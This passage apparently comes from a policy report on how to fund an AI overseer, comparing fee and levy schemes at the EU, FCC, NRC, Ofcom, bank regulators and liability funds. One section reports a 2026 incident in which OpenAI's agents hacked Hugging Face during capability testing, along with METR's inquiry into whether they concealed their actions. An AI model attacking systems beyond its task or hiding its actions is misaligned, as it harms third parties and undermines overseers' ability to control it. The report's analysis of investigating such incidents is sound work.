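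The judgment is not yet final. The Commission appealed the Meta ruling on 20 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*) and has also appealed the TikTok ruling. In February 2026 it gave lower priority to writing a proper method for counting users, according to Brandstätter and Bertuzzi's *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (2026). It has kept charging the fees. Platforms paid €54.8 million on time in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which lists eleven pending court cases over the fees, including the two appeals.

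Counting users is harder when setting a fee than when deciding which platforms to supervise. Garot's *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)* describes a separate case brought by the online retailer Zalando, in which the General Court said that overestimates do little harm when the only question is whether a platform is above or below 45 million. Under a per-user fee, each extra user raises a platform's bill, so platforms have a reason to count fewer. The court also noted that the minimum time someone must spend on a service to count as a user can range from 3 to 45 seconds. An AI overseer that charged by users would have to decide whether to count people who reach a model through another company's product.

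A cross-subsidy can also arise when a regulator returns a surplus in a later year, as the Commission's accounts show. The Commission expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It will deduct the surplus of about €15.7 million from its estimate for 2027. Platforms that have left the scheme by then will get none of the credit, and new platforms will share in it without having contributed to the surplus. The five-developer example avoided this by crediting each developer for its own overpayment.

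Outsiders cannot easily apply Faulhaber's tests to the fee because the Commission publishes its spending by type, such as staff, software and experts, but not by platform. They cannot tell how much it spent on X or how much it would save if it did not supervise Amazon.

The fee will soon apply to an AI developer, OpenAI, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation rests on ChatGPT's search feature, for which OpenAI reports 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes this as only a slice of ChatGPT's use. If OpenAI's corporate group makes a loss in the year used to set its fee cap, it will owe nothing, and the other companies that pay the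 fee will cover the supervision of ChatGPT.

### Broadcasters and the companies that don't pay

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephones and satellites, divides its costs among the industries it regulates based on its own staff numbers. Congress requires it to collect its entire budget for salaries and expenses from those industries, which was $416.1 million in fiscal year 2026, according to the FCC's *Review of the Commission’s Assessment and Collection of Regulatory Fees* (2026).

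The FCC counts the staff in its main licensing offices who work directly on each industry, plus some staff elsewhere whose work it can trace to a particular industry. An industry's share of these staff determines its share of the whole budget, including overheads. Broadcasters and cable companies accounted for about 29 per cent, so they owed $122.7 million. The FCC then uses a simpler measure to divide the bill within each industry. For example, a full-power television station pays $0.00709 for each person its signal reaches, or $7,090 for a million people.

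This method follows the work much more closely than the EU's, but it can produce sudden changes in the bills of small groups. In 2026 the FCC increased the staff it assigned to undersea cables and similar international links from eight to nine, while its total directly assigned staff fell from 445.5 to 379.5. As a result, the bill for operators of those links rose by 41 per cent, from $7.0 million to $9.9 million. A group representing cable operators asked the FCC to limit the increase to 10 per cent, but the FCC refused because other payers would have had to cover the difference. An AI overseer that charged by staff hours would have the same problem with any developer that accounted for a small part of its work.

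Broadcasters mainly complain that other companies pay nothing. In 2025 the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) and several satellite companies asked the FCC to charge broadband providers and large technology firms, arguing that these companies also rely on its work. The FCC declined (The Desk, 2025). The NAB asked again in 2026, saying it was "neither fair nor sustainable" for broadcasters and other older media to finance the agency alone, according to TV Technology's *NAB Asks FCC to Shift Regulatory Fee Burden to Big Tech, Broadband*. In August the FCC again refused to add new groups of payers. TV Technology's *FCC Raises Regulatory Fees for TV Stations* notes that these would have included internet television services such as YouTube TV.

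The FCC says it adds a group of fee payers only when it can trace significant staff time to overseeing that group. It has done so several times, for example with foreign-licensed satellites in 2020. But outsiders find it hard to show where staff time goes because the FCC holds the records. The State Associations (2026), which represent broadcasters in individual states, called the process opaque and said that without more data they could not identify other work the FCC should reclassify.

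The FCC answered that its published reports give payers enough information, and that more detailed records would take staff time without changing the result. It also noted that the state associations had persuaded it to adjust its figures in 2021. Its past record weakens this defence. In 2012 Congress's auditors found that the FCC had not checked its division of staff among industries for 13 years. It now checks every year, which is an improvement, but payers still can't verify the figures.

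The law exempts some of the non-payers, including government bodies, non-profit organisations and amateur radio operators. The FCC also excuses anyone who would owe $1,000 or less, because collecting the money would cost about as much as it brought in. Paying companies cover the cost of overseeing all of them. The FCC defends this by arguing that everyone in an industry benefits from its oversight, including those who do not pay. This is a beneficiary-pays argument, but the arrangement would be a cross-subsidy under Faulhaber's incremental test.

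The FCC treats much of its engineering, enforcement and consumer work as benefiting the agency and the public as a whole. Cost causation would suggest that taxpayers should pay for that work, but Congress has set their net contribution at zero. The FCC has no other source of money for it, so it has to charge licence-holders. A legislature that made AI developers fund an overseer's entire budget would create the same problem, even if it carefully defined which work the developers cause.

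New York's insurers, whose assessments help fund the state's Department of Financial Services, complained in court that some of the money went to programmes outside insurance regulation. A legislature may be able to authorise such spending as a tax, but cost causation does not support it. If an AI overseer added $6 million of unrelated spending to the $57 million pool, its three developers would pay $63 million for oversight that cost $57 million. Only removing the $6 million from the pool would correct this, because the developers as a group would otherwise pay more than their stand-alone cost under any formula.

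### Foreign and open-weight models

The same test applies when an overseer studies a foreign developer that it cannot charge. Suppose a fourth developer, F, is based abroad. Testing its models with the overseer's existing core office and laboratory adds $6 million a year, raising the total to $63 million. If A, B and C paid all of it, they would be subsidising the study of F, because overseeing the three of them alone would cost $57 million.

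Taxpayers should therefore pay at least $6 million, but they could reasonably pay more, since work on F's models also uses the office and laboratory. Under the Shapley value, F's share would be $17 million, which covers its direct cost, a quarter of the core office and a third of the laboratory. The combined bill for A, B and C would fall from $57 million to $46 million. Either amount passes Faulhaber's tests. The lower figure suits an overseer created mainly to supervise domestic companies, and the higher one an overseer that the government would also have wanted for intelligence about foreign AI.

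The EU and the US cover comparable costs from different sources. The Commission pays for its work on platforms below the 45-million-user threshold from the general EU budget. In 2025 it spent €46.1 million under the Digital Services Act, of which €3.6 million, including the cost of this work, went to tasks the fee does not cover. The FCC adds the cost of regulating non-payers to everyone else's fees. The EU's approach is closer to cost causation, but it works only if staff record which platforms they are working on.

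A government can sometimes charge foreign companies for oversight. In 2021, the D.C. Circuit rejected foreign satellite operators' challenge to the FCC's decision to charge them. The operators had asked for access to the US market, and the FCC did much the same work to check their applications as it did for American ones. By the same reasoning, an overseer could charge a foreign AI developer that sells access to its model in the country, especially if the developer needs approval to do so.

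This reasoning does not work as well for an open-weight model published abroad, because people can download it without the developer asking anyone for access. The overseer might still need to test the model, perhaps urgently, and would have no developer to bill. If a domestic company sells a service built on the model, the overseer could charge that company for testing the service. Billing the company for a study of the original model would be harder to justify, since the overseer would probably want to study a capable open-weight model even if nobody sold services built on it.

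Domestic open-weight developers are easier to charge, at least before release. If users later alter the model and the overseer has to test popular altered versions, it could bill a company that makes one and is large enough to fall under the law. Taxpayers or the levy would have to cover the rest, and using the levy would charge developers of closed models for work their models did not make necessary.

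### Developers below the threshold

Thresholds protect small companies from the cost of regulation, but they can create cross-subsidies. If the overseer does no work on a small developer, charging it nothing passes both tests. A cross-subsidy arises when a small developer does use the overseer's time, for example by training an unexpectedly capable model.

The FCC's $1,000 limit is easy to defend because it is based on the cost of collection. The $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 is far above any collection cost, so a levy that used it would need another reason for exempting companies below it, such as protecting new competitors. That may be a good reason, but protecting competitors benefits the public, so it makes sense for taxpayers to fund any oversight that exempt companies need.

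A threshold also makes a growing company's levy jump. Suppose developer E has revenue just above the $500 million threshold, doesn't need the laboratory and costs $1 million a year to test. Under the Shapley value, E would owe $4 million when it joined A, B and C, made up of its direct cost and a quarter of the $12 million core office. This is 0.8 per cent of its revenue, and it would owe nothing if its revenue were just below the threshold.

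The overseer could instead charge E only its incremental cost of $1 million at first. A, B and C would pay the same $57 million as before E arrived, so nobody would be subsidising E. But these established developers would keep paying for a core office that E also uses. In the gas storage case, the D.C. Circuit wanted a reason for FERC's different treatment of new and old customers. A temporary discount for companies that have just crossed a threshold would be easier to justify than a permanent one.

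Someone also has to pay for finding out which companies have crossed the threshold. Under the EU's rules, the platforms that already pay the fee cover the Commission's work on deciding whether to designate others. This work is cheap when companies publish their own user counts. Checking how much computing power a secretive AI company has used could cost much more, and if the company turned out to be below the threshold, the established developers would pay for the check.

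### Charges from more than one government

A developer may have to answer to a state, the federal government and the EU at once, and each could charge for oversight. Paying several charges is fine if each covers different work. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) has complained that broadcasters pay for their satellite earth stations as well as their broadcasting licences, but the second fee is not a double charge if the FCC does separate work on each licence and counts it only once. The NAB has a stronger point about the size of the increase in earth station fees. The number of stations fell from 4,000 to 3,250 in a year while the total charged for them rose by nearly 19 per cent, so the average charge per station rose by more than 40 per cent.

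Two overseers may also repeat each other's work. Suppose, ignoring joint costs, that a federal overseer spends $12 million testing A's models, and a state overseer needs the same results plus $2 million of its own analysis. If each does all the work itself, they spend $26 million, and A can owe the whole amount without any cross-subsidy. Faulhaber's tests would not detect the duplication because they take each overseer's costs as given. The complaint is that the second set of tests is wasteful, so the remedy is for one government to accept the other's results.

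If the state relies on the federal results, total spending falls to $14 million. If both overseers still bill A as though each had done the tests, A is charged twice for them and pays $26 million for $14 million of work. To avoid this, the federal overseer could charge A $12 million and the state could charge A $2 million. Under the Shapley value, the overseers would share the cost of the tests equally, so the federal overseer would recover $6 million and the state $8 million. A pays $14 million either way. The second method is fairer to the federal overseer's other payers if that overseer has included some of the cost of A's tests in its joint costs, but it requires the two governments to share their accounts.

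Double charging could also occur within the EU. The platform fee already covers some work on AI, including investigating how X uses Grok and, soon, supervising ChatGPT's search feature. If the EU created a levy for the AI Office's supervision of AI models, it would need to keep the two sets of costs separate. The Commission already has a basis for this, because its platform fee counts only the time staff spend on tasks listed in the Digital Services Act. If an investigator spent half a year on ChatGPT's search results and half on the underlying model, each levy could cover half the cost of that time. It would be harder to divide the cost of a single test used for both kinds of supervision, so the EU would need a rule for sharing it before billing companies.

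## Paying for incident response

An overseer can forecast roughly how many models it will test next year, but not how many incidents it will face or how bad they will be. Suppose, for illustration, that incident response costs $1 million in nine years out of ten, to keep investigators on standby, and $31 million in the other. The average is $4 million a year, and a levy of that size would cover the costs if the bad year came last. If the bad year came third, the overseer would have saved only $6 million by then and would be $21 million short.

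Developers may object to paying $4 million in a year when nothing happens. The D.C. Circuit accepted this kind of charge for standby electricity customers, because being ready costs money whether or not anyone needs help. It is harder to decide who should pay when an incident has no known source or the company that caused it has no money.

### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. An overseer that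 began work on 16 July would therefore have had nobody to bill for the first four days.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the outside inquiry that followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether those models had tried to hide their actions, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where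 the report notes it.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and the agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The three researchers could not read all this in six days, so they relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse it, and this presumably used most of the credits.

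The $400,000 covers only part of the cost of responding to the incident. It leaves out the researchers' time, which METR's donors presumably funded, and the time of staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and has not said what they cost. The headline of Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) put the cost to OpenAI in the millions. An inquiry that also covered the excluded topics would have cost more.

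### Billing the responsible developer

The simplest way to recover the cost of incident response is to bill the responsible developer. The overseer's staff record their hours and expenses from the first day, and the overseer sends an invoice once it has identified the developer. US law encourages federal agencies to recover the cost of services from identifiable recipients, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges for much of its work this way, at $337 an hour.

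The Hugging Face inquiry gives a rough idea of such a bill. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July, and METR published its report four weeks later. Assuming three investigators worked on it full time, they would have spent 480 hours, which would cost about $162,000 at the NRC's rate. Including the credits at face value, OpenAI would have owed about $562,000.

Part of that bill would be circular, because the overseer would buy $400,000 of model use from OpenAI and then charge OpenAI for it. If the overseer used a rival's model instead, OpenAI would lose the $400,000 and might then dispute how much analysis the inquiry needed.

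Whoever pays for an inquiry also has an interest in its scope. OpenAI could negotiate the questions because its inquiry was voluntary, but under a billing rule, a developer with that power would be negotiating its own bill. At OpenAI's request, METR added a question about whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Under a billing rule, the answer could reduce what OpenAI pays, because it might ask the makers of the test to share the cost.

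METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited the team back twice, first to clarify how it had put together the data and later to provide a more complete set of transcripts. Under hourly billing, OpenAI would have paid for those extra days, which would give a developer a reason to hand over complete records at the start.

Billing the company responsible for an incident fits cost causation well, but only when that company is known and able to pay. It provides no money for the first days of a response or for investigators in years with few incidents. It may also discourage companies from reporting incidents.

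### A standing fund

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund lets the Coast Guard pay for the response to a spill immediately, without first identifying the responsible party. The government then recovers what it can from the company responsible and returns the money to the fund. Congress created the fund in 1986, and a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products began to finance it in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled about 11 million gallons in Alaska.

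The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) traces the tax's rise from 5 cents a barrel in 1990 to 9 cents from 2017. The tax lapsed from 1995 until 2006, in 2019, and again after 31 December 2025. Because of the latest lapse, the IRS, the US tax authority, cut its combined rate for 2026 from 27 cents to 18 cents a barrel. The remaining 18 cents goes to Superfund, a separate programme for hazardous substances.

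The fund does not need the tax for now. Its balance grew from $485 million in fiscal year 2006 to $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024, when it earned $362 million in interest, more than it had been spending each year. Congress limits the money available without a new vote to $150 million a year, and spending on any single incident to $1.5 billion. After an explosion at a Smitty Supply site in August 2025, the government arranged a $75 million advance for the cleanup, according to OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery*, a record of how agencies may spend their budgets. Another OpenOMB record shows a $45 million advance for cleanups around the country.

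If the responsible company cannot pay, the fund covers the cost up to $1.5 billion per incident. The law also caps the liability of responsible companies in many cases, and a company that spends more than its cap can ask the fund for the difference. Other oil companies therefore pay, through their taxes, for part of some spills they did not cause. The fund was hardly needed for the largest spill, the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, because BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion directly, seven times the fund's 2024 balance. If a company unable to pay had caused a similar spill, the fund's limit would have covered about 2 per cent of the cost.

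The fund also pays to clean up spills of crude oil from oil sands, which the IRS concluded in 2011 was not subject to the tax. An AI fund would have the same gap if its investigators handled incidents involving developers below the levy's threshold or foreign models.

An AI fund could use a small charge on revenue instead of a tax per barrel. In the three-developer example, a charge of 0.01 per cent of AI revenue would raise $10 million a year, with A paying $4 million, B $5 million and C $1 million. The overseer could have spent this money between 16 and 20 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. But the fund would be nearly empty at first. Congress started the oil spill fund with money transferred from older liability funds. AI has no older funds, so the government would probably have to lend the money for the first few years.

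### Charging every operator after an accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear plant owners promise to pay after an accident instead of paying into a large standing fund. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the law aimed to ensure that the public could collect compensation and to remove a barrier to private investment in nuclear power.

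The scheme has two main layers, and the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives figures for 2025. Owners buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident causes more than $500 million of covered damage, every licence-holder in the scheme owes a share of the excess, called a retrospective premium, of up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, these retrospective premiums could raise about $15 billion.

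Suppose an accident caused $2 billion of damage. Insurance would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the other $1.5 billion at about $15.8 million per reactor, including owners who had nothing to do with the accident. If the damage exceeded the insurance and the maximum charges on all reactors, owners could owe another 5 per cent of the maximum, about $7.9 million per reactor. That brings the total available to a little over $16 billion. Beyond this, Congress has committed only to deciding whether more relief is needed.

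The costs of the worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, did not reach the second layer. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, below the first layer's limit of $140 million at the time. The last of the litigation ended in 2003.

Price-Anderson covers compensation for the public but not the regulator's investigation, so an AI overseer would borrow only its method of collecting money from operators after an accident. This avoids building up a large balance that may never be needed, but operators have to pay just when the whole industry may be in difficulty.

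It also depends on having many payers. If the owner of one reactor went bankrupt, the second layer would shrink by about 1 per cent. If one of three AI developers went bankrupt after causing an incident, the group would lose a third of its payers, and half its revenue if that developer was B. Cost causation gives the others little reason to pay, because they neither caused the incident nor could have prevented it. A stronger argument is that they all benefit from the same protection, but that is a beneficiary-pays argument.

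### General taxation

Public money can fund a response before anyone has traced the incident to its source. Even the NRC, which must recover most of its budget through fees on the industry, leaves some general work to taxpayers. For fiscal year 2026, it must recover about $819.4 million of its $971.5 million budget. The excluded items include $14.4 million for homeland security work that is not specific to any one licence-holder.

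It makes sense for taxpayers to pay for incidents caused by foreign models or by criminals nobody can identify, but tax money is not always available quickly. A $30 million response would cost three times CAISI's annual allocation, and an agency on stopgap funding could not easily increase its spending. The government would have to take money from other work or ask the legislature for more.

A public budget would work better if incidents became frequent enough to forecast. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents in which AI agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Thirty inquiries a year at $562,000 each would cost about $17 million. An ordinary annual levy could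 also cover spending this regular, and only rare large incidents would need other funding.

### The same incidents under each device

The table uses the three-developer example to compare two cases. The first is a $562,000 inquiry, like METR's, into an incident that developer A caused. The second is a $30 million response to an incident whose source nobody can establish. In both cases, retrospective premiums are based on AI revenue and there is no private insurance.

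| Device | Traced incident, $0.56m | Untraced incident, $30m |
|---|---|---|
| Billing afterwards | A pays $0.56m | Nobody pays, so the overseer is $30m short |
| Standing fund | The fund pays, then A repays $0.56m | The fund pays, using three years of charges: $12m from A, $15m from B and $3m from C |
| Retrospective premiums | A pays $0.22m, B $0.28m and C $0.06m | A pays $12m, B $15m and C $3m |
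| General taxation | Taxpayers pay $0.56m | Taxpayers pay $30m |

For the untraced incident, the fund and the retrospective premiums cost a developer that stays in the market the same amount, but at different times. A developer that entered just before the incident would have paid almost nothing into the fund but would owe a full share of the premiums. One that left just before it would have paid into the fund but would owe no premium.

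None of these devices matches what happened in July. OpenAI covered part of the cost by supplying credits, and METR's donors presumably paid for the researchers' time, even though OpenAI's agents had caused that cost.

### Combining the devices

An overseer could bill traceable costs to the developer that caused them and pool the rest. Suppose an incident caused by developer A costs $30 million. The response costs $24 million, including work done before anyone knew the source, since that work would not have been needed without A's incident. The overseer spends another $3 million checking whether the other developers' models behaved the same way, $2 million on B's and $1 million on C's. It spends the remaining $3 million building detection tools for all three developers.

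Anthropic similarly checked its own models after the Hugging Face attack and, as Fortune reported, found three unrelated cases. Charging OpenAI for that work would be hard, because the records and the incidents were Anthropic's. In the example, B and C therefore pay for the checks on their own models, and the three developers split the cost of the tools in proportion to AI revenue. A pays $25.2 million, B $3.5 million and C $1.3 million.

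The design is less convincing if A cannot pay. Suppose A goes bankrupt and the overseer recovers only $4 million from it. B and C still pay their $4.8 million, which leaves a gap of $21.2 million. A reserve could cover $10 million, and a retrospective premium capped at $4 million per developer could raise $8 million from B and C. Taxpayers would have to cover the remaining $3.2 million. B and C would then have paid $12.8 million for an incident that A caused, in addition to their earlier payments into the reserve.

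Requiring developers to insure against the cost of a response would reduce this gap. After Three Mile Island, the NRC became concerned that some owners might be unable to clean up their sites. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each reactor site. The same rule for AI would make A's insurer pay before the overseer asked B and C to contribute. Insurers might find the risk hard to price because there have been few costly incidents, so the overseer may need to start by requiring modest cover.

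The pool also needs a rule for incidents that nobody can trace. If criminals using a foreign model might have been responsible, it is unfair to charge domestic developers the whole cost. The legislature could have taxpayers cover a fixed share of the cost of untraced incidents, perhaps half. Any fixed share would be somewhat arbitrary, but the overseer would not have to argue over probabilities after each incident.

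Finally, the overseer must avoid charging twice for the same investigators. If the annual levy pays their salaries while they are on standby, billing A at the full hourly rate charges it for salaries that A, B and C have already paid. Pay and benefits account for about $154 of the NRC's $337 hourly rate, or about $74,000 of the charge for staff time in the Hugging Face example. The overseer could still bill the full $162,000 if it subtracted that amount from the next year's levy. A would then pay for the investigators' time, and B and C would get back their share.

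## Fees charged by existing regulators and the limits courts set

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has charged both annual fees and hourly bills for decades, and has detailed rules for keeping the two separate. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the US bank supervisors divide most of their costs among payers according to size. An American overseer could copy any of these approaches only as far as the legislature had authorised, and California voters have added a further test to the state constitution.

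### Nuclear licence-holders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must apply two fee laws in order. It first bills for work such as licence reviews and inspections under the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, which lets federal agencies charge identifiable recipients for services. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 then requires it to collect nearly all the rest of its budget in annual fees. For fiscal year 2026 the NRC expected about $188 million from service bills and $631 million from annual fees, so more than three-quarters of its fee income is a levy rather than payment for particular work.

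The nuclear industry's fee pool leaves out $152.6 million that taxpayers cover, including $13.7 million for fees that non-profit educational institutions do not pay and $10.4 million for discounts to small organisations. The FCC makes its paying companies cover the cost of exempt ones, but Congress avoided that cross-subsidy in the nuclear industry by taking these costs out of the pool.

Each year the NRC assigns its budget to classes of licence-holder and recalculates every annual fee. In 2026 it assigned $682.4 million to operating power reactors and subtracted the $158.6 million it expected to bill them for services. After small adjustments, it divided the remaining $527.6 million equally among 95 reactors. The subtraction prevents double charging, but a fall in billable work then raises the annual fee unless the budget falls too. Expected service bills fell $15.5 million from the year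 before, partly because the NRC had finished a large design review and become quicker at renewing licences. That drop accounts for more than half of the $27.6 million increase in the reactors' combined annual fees.

One small NRC charge follows causation more closely. The NRC spends about $3.3 million on low-level radioactive waste, but states regulate all four disposal sites, so it has no site operators to charge. Instead, it charges the licence-holders that produce the waste, according to volume, and reactors pay 91 per cent. An AI overseer that inspected data centres it could not charge might similarly divide the cost among developers according to how much each used them.

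Under the ADVANCE Act of 2024, companies seeking approval for advanced reactors, which use newer designs, pay $154 an hour for certain work instead of $337. A review that took 10,000 hours would cost an applicant $1.54 million at the lower rate, which is $1.83 million less than at the full rate. Most of that difference would be overheads that the NRC still had to pay. Congress also moved these costs to taxpayers, at $19.4 million in 2026, so existing reactors do not subsidise their future competitors. According to the NRC, applicants pay nothing for an introductory meeting, but billing starts once the discussion becomes technical. A legislature could use the same design to help new AI developers, charging them roughly their incremental cost without raising the bills of established ones.

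The 2019 law limits a reactor's annual fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level plus inflation. The newer caps on licence review fees respond to the main complaint about the system, that an agency billing by the hour profits from working slowly. President Trump made that complaint in the May 2025 executive order that told the NRC to adopt the caps. The agency's own reason, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*, is that applicants will know their maximum fees in advance.

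The NRC's yearly corrections for unpaid and late bills do not return money when the agency spends less than its budget. The CMA avoids this problem by billing after it has spent the money.

### Online services in Britain

Ofcom sent its first invoices under the Online Safety Act 2023 in October 2026. The government's *Guidance to the regulator about fees relating to the Online Safety Act* requires the fees to meet but not exceed Ofcom's annual cost of online safety work, so that taxpayers pay nothing.

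Under Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025), each company pays the same percentage of its "qualifying worldwide revenue", which Ofcom calculates by dividing its total cost by the payers' combined revenue. A company owes a fee if this revenue is at least £250 million, unless it earns less than £10 million from UK users. Kendall, then technology secretary, accepted the £250 million threshold on Ofcom's recommendation in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* (2025). More than 40 companies notified Ofcom that they were liable for the first year, 2026/27, when fees were based on 2024 revenue.

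Qualifying revenue covers only the parts of a service where people may encounter other users' posts, search results or pornography. A company has to divide mixed revenue on a "just and reasonable" basis, and Ofcom expects it to count money that it would not have earned without the regulated part. An AI levy could similarly count the revenue that a company would not have earned without the assistant in its office software. The regulator would still need to do some work to check that figure. In the first year, Ofcom had to formally request more information because some companies' notifications did not explain their figures well enough.

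SCL's *Ofcom publishes approach for setting fees and maximum penalties* (2025) gives an early Ofcom estimate that the fee would be 0.02 to 0.03 per cent of qualifying revenue. At that rate a company just over the threshold would owe £50,000 to £75,000, so crossing it would have little effect. The exemption for companies with less than £10 million of revenue from UK users can produce a larger jump. A company with £5 billion of qualifying revenue would owe nothing if £9.9 million of it came from UK users, but £1 million to £1.5 million if that figure reached £10 million. The fee could then be up to 15 per cent of its UK revenue.

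Ofcom has no cap on an individual company's fee. Part 6 of the Act requires it to publish what it collected and spent each year, and to carry any surplus or deficit into later fees. A company that leaves the scheme after a surplus could therefore lose its share of the credit, as platforms can under the EU's fee. The Act also lets Ofcom recover its start-up costs through additional fees. An AI overseer would probably need a similar power if the government lent it money before it sent its first invoices. Developers that entered later might object to paying those costs, as eastern utilities did when American Electric Power wanted them to pay for lines it had already built.

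In the High Court, Meta is challenging Ofcom's use of worldwide revenue to calculate fees and maximum fines. Meta wants both to reflect the services regulated in each country. *Meta challenges Ofcom's online safety fine maths in UK court* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer argued that companies like Meta could bear "the vast majority of Ofcom's costs" although the law covers many services. In May, Ofcom told Reuters that Meta was objecting to fees based on qualifying worldwide revenue.

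Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Counting only UK revenue would usually lower that maximum, but not the total Ofcom collects in fees, because its costs would be the same. It could change each company's share of that total. Suppose two companies share a £70 million pool. X earns £100 billion worldwide and £5 billion in the UK, while Y earns £10 billion and £2 billion. X pays £63.6 million if Ofcom counts worldwide revenue and £50 million if it counts UK revenue, and Y pays the rest. If both earned the same proportion of their revenue in the UK, the change would not affect either bill.

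Ofcom told the court that it had struck a careful balance and that its rules set the maximum fine, not the amount it would impose. The second point does not address the complaint about fees, because companies owe those in full. Under cost causation, UK revenue is probably a better proxy for the work of protecting UK users, but a service can have many users in a country and earn little there.

Alexandros Antoniou, a media law academic whom Stanciuc cites, thought Meta's broadest challenge would be hard to sustain. The court had still not ruled at the start of November, according to InternetUA's *Meta, TikTok та X програли суд проти британського регулятора* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta takes Ofcom to the High Court* notes that if Meta wins, refunds may follow and Ofcom would have to recalculate every company's share.

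### Large banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, charges the largest banking groups for their supervision under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The total charge equals the expenses its board estimates are necessary or appropriate for supervising them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Assessment Fees*. Each group pays $50,000 plus an amount that depends on its assets. The Federal Reserve averages its estimated expenses over three years to prevent sudden jumps, and passes the money to the Treasury.

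The Federal Reserve (2020) raised the asset threshold for paying its supervision fees from $50 billion to $100 billion after Congress relaxed the rules for smaller banking groups. It also adjusted the charge for groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion to reflect changes in how it supervises them. Because the fees cover only the supervision of groups that pay, raising the threshold should not have moved the cost of supervising smaller groups onto larger ones. An AI law could protect payers in the same way if its threshold later changed.

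The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with national charters, publishes a schedule of rates, like income tax bands, and applies them to each bank's assets. The rates fall as a bank grows, presumably because a bank with ten times the assets does not take ten times the work to examine. The OCC's income can rise with bank assets even if its costs do not, so it has to change the rates to correct an imbalance. For the September 2025 payment, the OCC (2025) cut its rates by 30 per cent on assets below $40 billion and by 22 per cent on assets above that.

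The OCC also charges riskier banks more because they need more supervision. Supervisors rate banks from 1, the soundest, to 5. Banks rated 3 pay a surcharge of 50 per cent of their assessment, and banks rated 4 or 5 pay a surcharge of 100 per cent. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that the OCC raised the cap on the assets used to calculate the surcharge from $40 billion to $250 billion for 2025.

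Suppose a bank with $100 billion of assets owes an assessment of $11 million, including $5 million for the first $40 billion (both fee amounts are illustrative). With a rating of 3, it would have paid a $2.5 million surcharge under the old cap and would pay $5.5 million under the new one. Under the old cap, the surcharge was a smaller proportion of the assessment for large troubled banks than for small ones, so the change brings the charge closer to cost causation if large banks' problems take correspondingly more work to supervise.

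National banks have long complained that they pay for all their supervision while some competitors do not. A bank with a state charter pays its state regulator, but the federal agencies that also examine it do not bill it for this. A national bank can reduce its costs by switching to a state charter, which gives the national banks' federal regulator, the OCC, a reason to keep its fees down. Two AI overseers with overlapping powers could face the same pressure if developers could choose between them.

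### Fees under the 1952 Act

The US Supreme Court interpreted the 1952 Act that allows the NRC to bill for services in two decisions issued on the same day in 1974. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, the FCC had charged cable companies 30 cents per subscriber per year to recover the whole cost of regulating them. The Court sent the fee back to the agency. Justice Douglas reasoned that a fee normally pays for something the payer has asked for and other people do not receive, such as a permit. Some of the FCC's work on cable television must have benefited the public, and the agency could not charge cable companies for that work.

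In *Federal Power Commission v. New England Power*, the Supreme Court considered annual charges that the Commission, FERC's predecessor, had imposed on the electricity and gas companies it regulated. The Court held that the Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 lets an agency charge a particular company for a specific service, but not bill a whole industry.

The Court interpreted the Act narrowly because it doubted that Congress had meant to give every agency a power to tax. The Court's test is closer to beneficiary pays than to cost causation. The FCC would not have spent money on cable regulation without cable companies, but causing that cost was not enough to make them pay for it under the 1952 Act.

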